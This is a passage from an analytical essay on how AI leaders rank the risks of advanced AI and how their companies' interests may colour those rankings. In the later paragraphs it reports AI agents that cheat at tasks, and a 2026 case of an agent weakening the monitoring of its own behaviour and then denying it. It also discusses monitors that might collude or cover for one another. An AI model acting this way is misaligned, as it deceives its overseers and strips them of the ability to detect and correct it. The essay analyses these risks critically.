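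The last of these is close to gradual disempowerment, which is notable because it could come from selling a popular product that works as intended. Listing a hostile power first, however, suits an American developer, since the obvious response is to make sure that American companies develop powerful AI first. In their later proposal for keeping people in control, Altman and Greg Brockman put more weight on competition as a protection against concentrated power. Competition does disperse power, but it also suits a company that wants to sell its AI to everybody. In September 2026, OpenAI supported a slower pace, even though slowing down would go against its commercial interests.

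Dario Amodei has been more careful about ranking. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) set out to map the risks of "powerful AI", meaning millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. In January he thought it might be only one or two years away. But he wrote that nothing in the essay was "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", so it shouldn't be read as a list of probabilities. He also wanted rules to stay limited until there was stronger evidence of imminent danger, but by November he was proposing a law that could block training.

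Amodei ranked those who might misuse AI to take power by severity, putting the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies that are competitive in AI, non-democratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies. Fear of the Chinese Communist Party supports his company's case for remaining a leading AI developer. His inclusion of AI companies is better evidence of what he really thinks, because it gives others a reason to regulate his own.

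Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard, gives the most explicit ranking. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026), which he says represents neither employer, he imagines that the arrival of very capable AI has gone badly and asks how. His families of scenarios include misuse, loss of control, concentration of power among a few people, a shift of power towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess", in which many things go wrong and nobody can point to one event or cause. He guesses that if things do go badly, it will be through a hot mess.

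The hot mess overlaps considerably with adaptation failure, but it is also a catch-all, and forecasters easily assign high probability to broad categories. "Other scenarios" also had the highest median in the 2020 survey. But concentration of power is the danger that most shapes his advice. He is "particularly concerned" about it, and opposes broad restrictions that would reduce competition between AI providers or reserve advanced AI for a select few. This emphasis is consistent with his forecast if concentrated power is easier to avoid.

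Barak worries less about AI that schemes, because he thinks today's models show only "bounded misalignment", meaning that a model may cheat at its task or break a rule to finish it, but doesn't pretend to do the task while pursuing something unrelated. If so, a second model can monitor the first without the two colluding, and adding more monitors catches more failures. He accepts that scheming could emerge in more capable systems. Once AI does much of the work of building AI, he expects misalignment to shrink or grow rather than stay level, and he is optimistic that developers can make it shrink.

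Most of the incidents of 2026 fit this description, because the agents were trying to finish tasks people had given them. The cases that OpenAI disclosed in October fit it less well. An agent that weakens the monitoring of its own behaviour and then denies doing so may still be pursuing its task, but it has undermined the protection that Barak relies on. His argument still holds if other monitors notice, as somebody evidently did in those cases, but not if the monitors start to cover for one another.

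Barak also disagrees with Anthropic about how to stop a power grab. In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help with one. Barak thinks good character helps, but he believes a defence has already failed if it depends on AI acting heroically. An AI working inside a classified system can't go home, talk to a neighbour and read the news, so it may be unable to tell an ordinary order from part of a coup. He also doesn't want AI to decide for itself when to leak secrets. Instead, he would use AI to watch officials, because it can read every document and then have its memory erased.

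This requires legislatures and courts to have good AI of their own, and he notes that both have adopted it more slowly than the executive. He thinks a permanent underclass is politically untenable as long as democracy survives, because voters hurt by AI would force the government to respond. His confidence about inequality therefore depends on the same institutions he worries are too slow.

OpenAI would gain from much of this advice, since wide access and competition mean more customers and fewer restrictions. It would gain less from his call for AI companies to be more open about how they use their models internally. Employees seldom ask for more outside scrutiny of their employer, so that call deserves more weight than his case for wide distribution, which has to be judged on its arguments.
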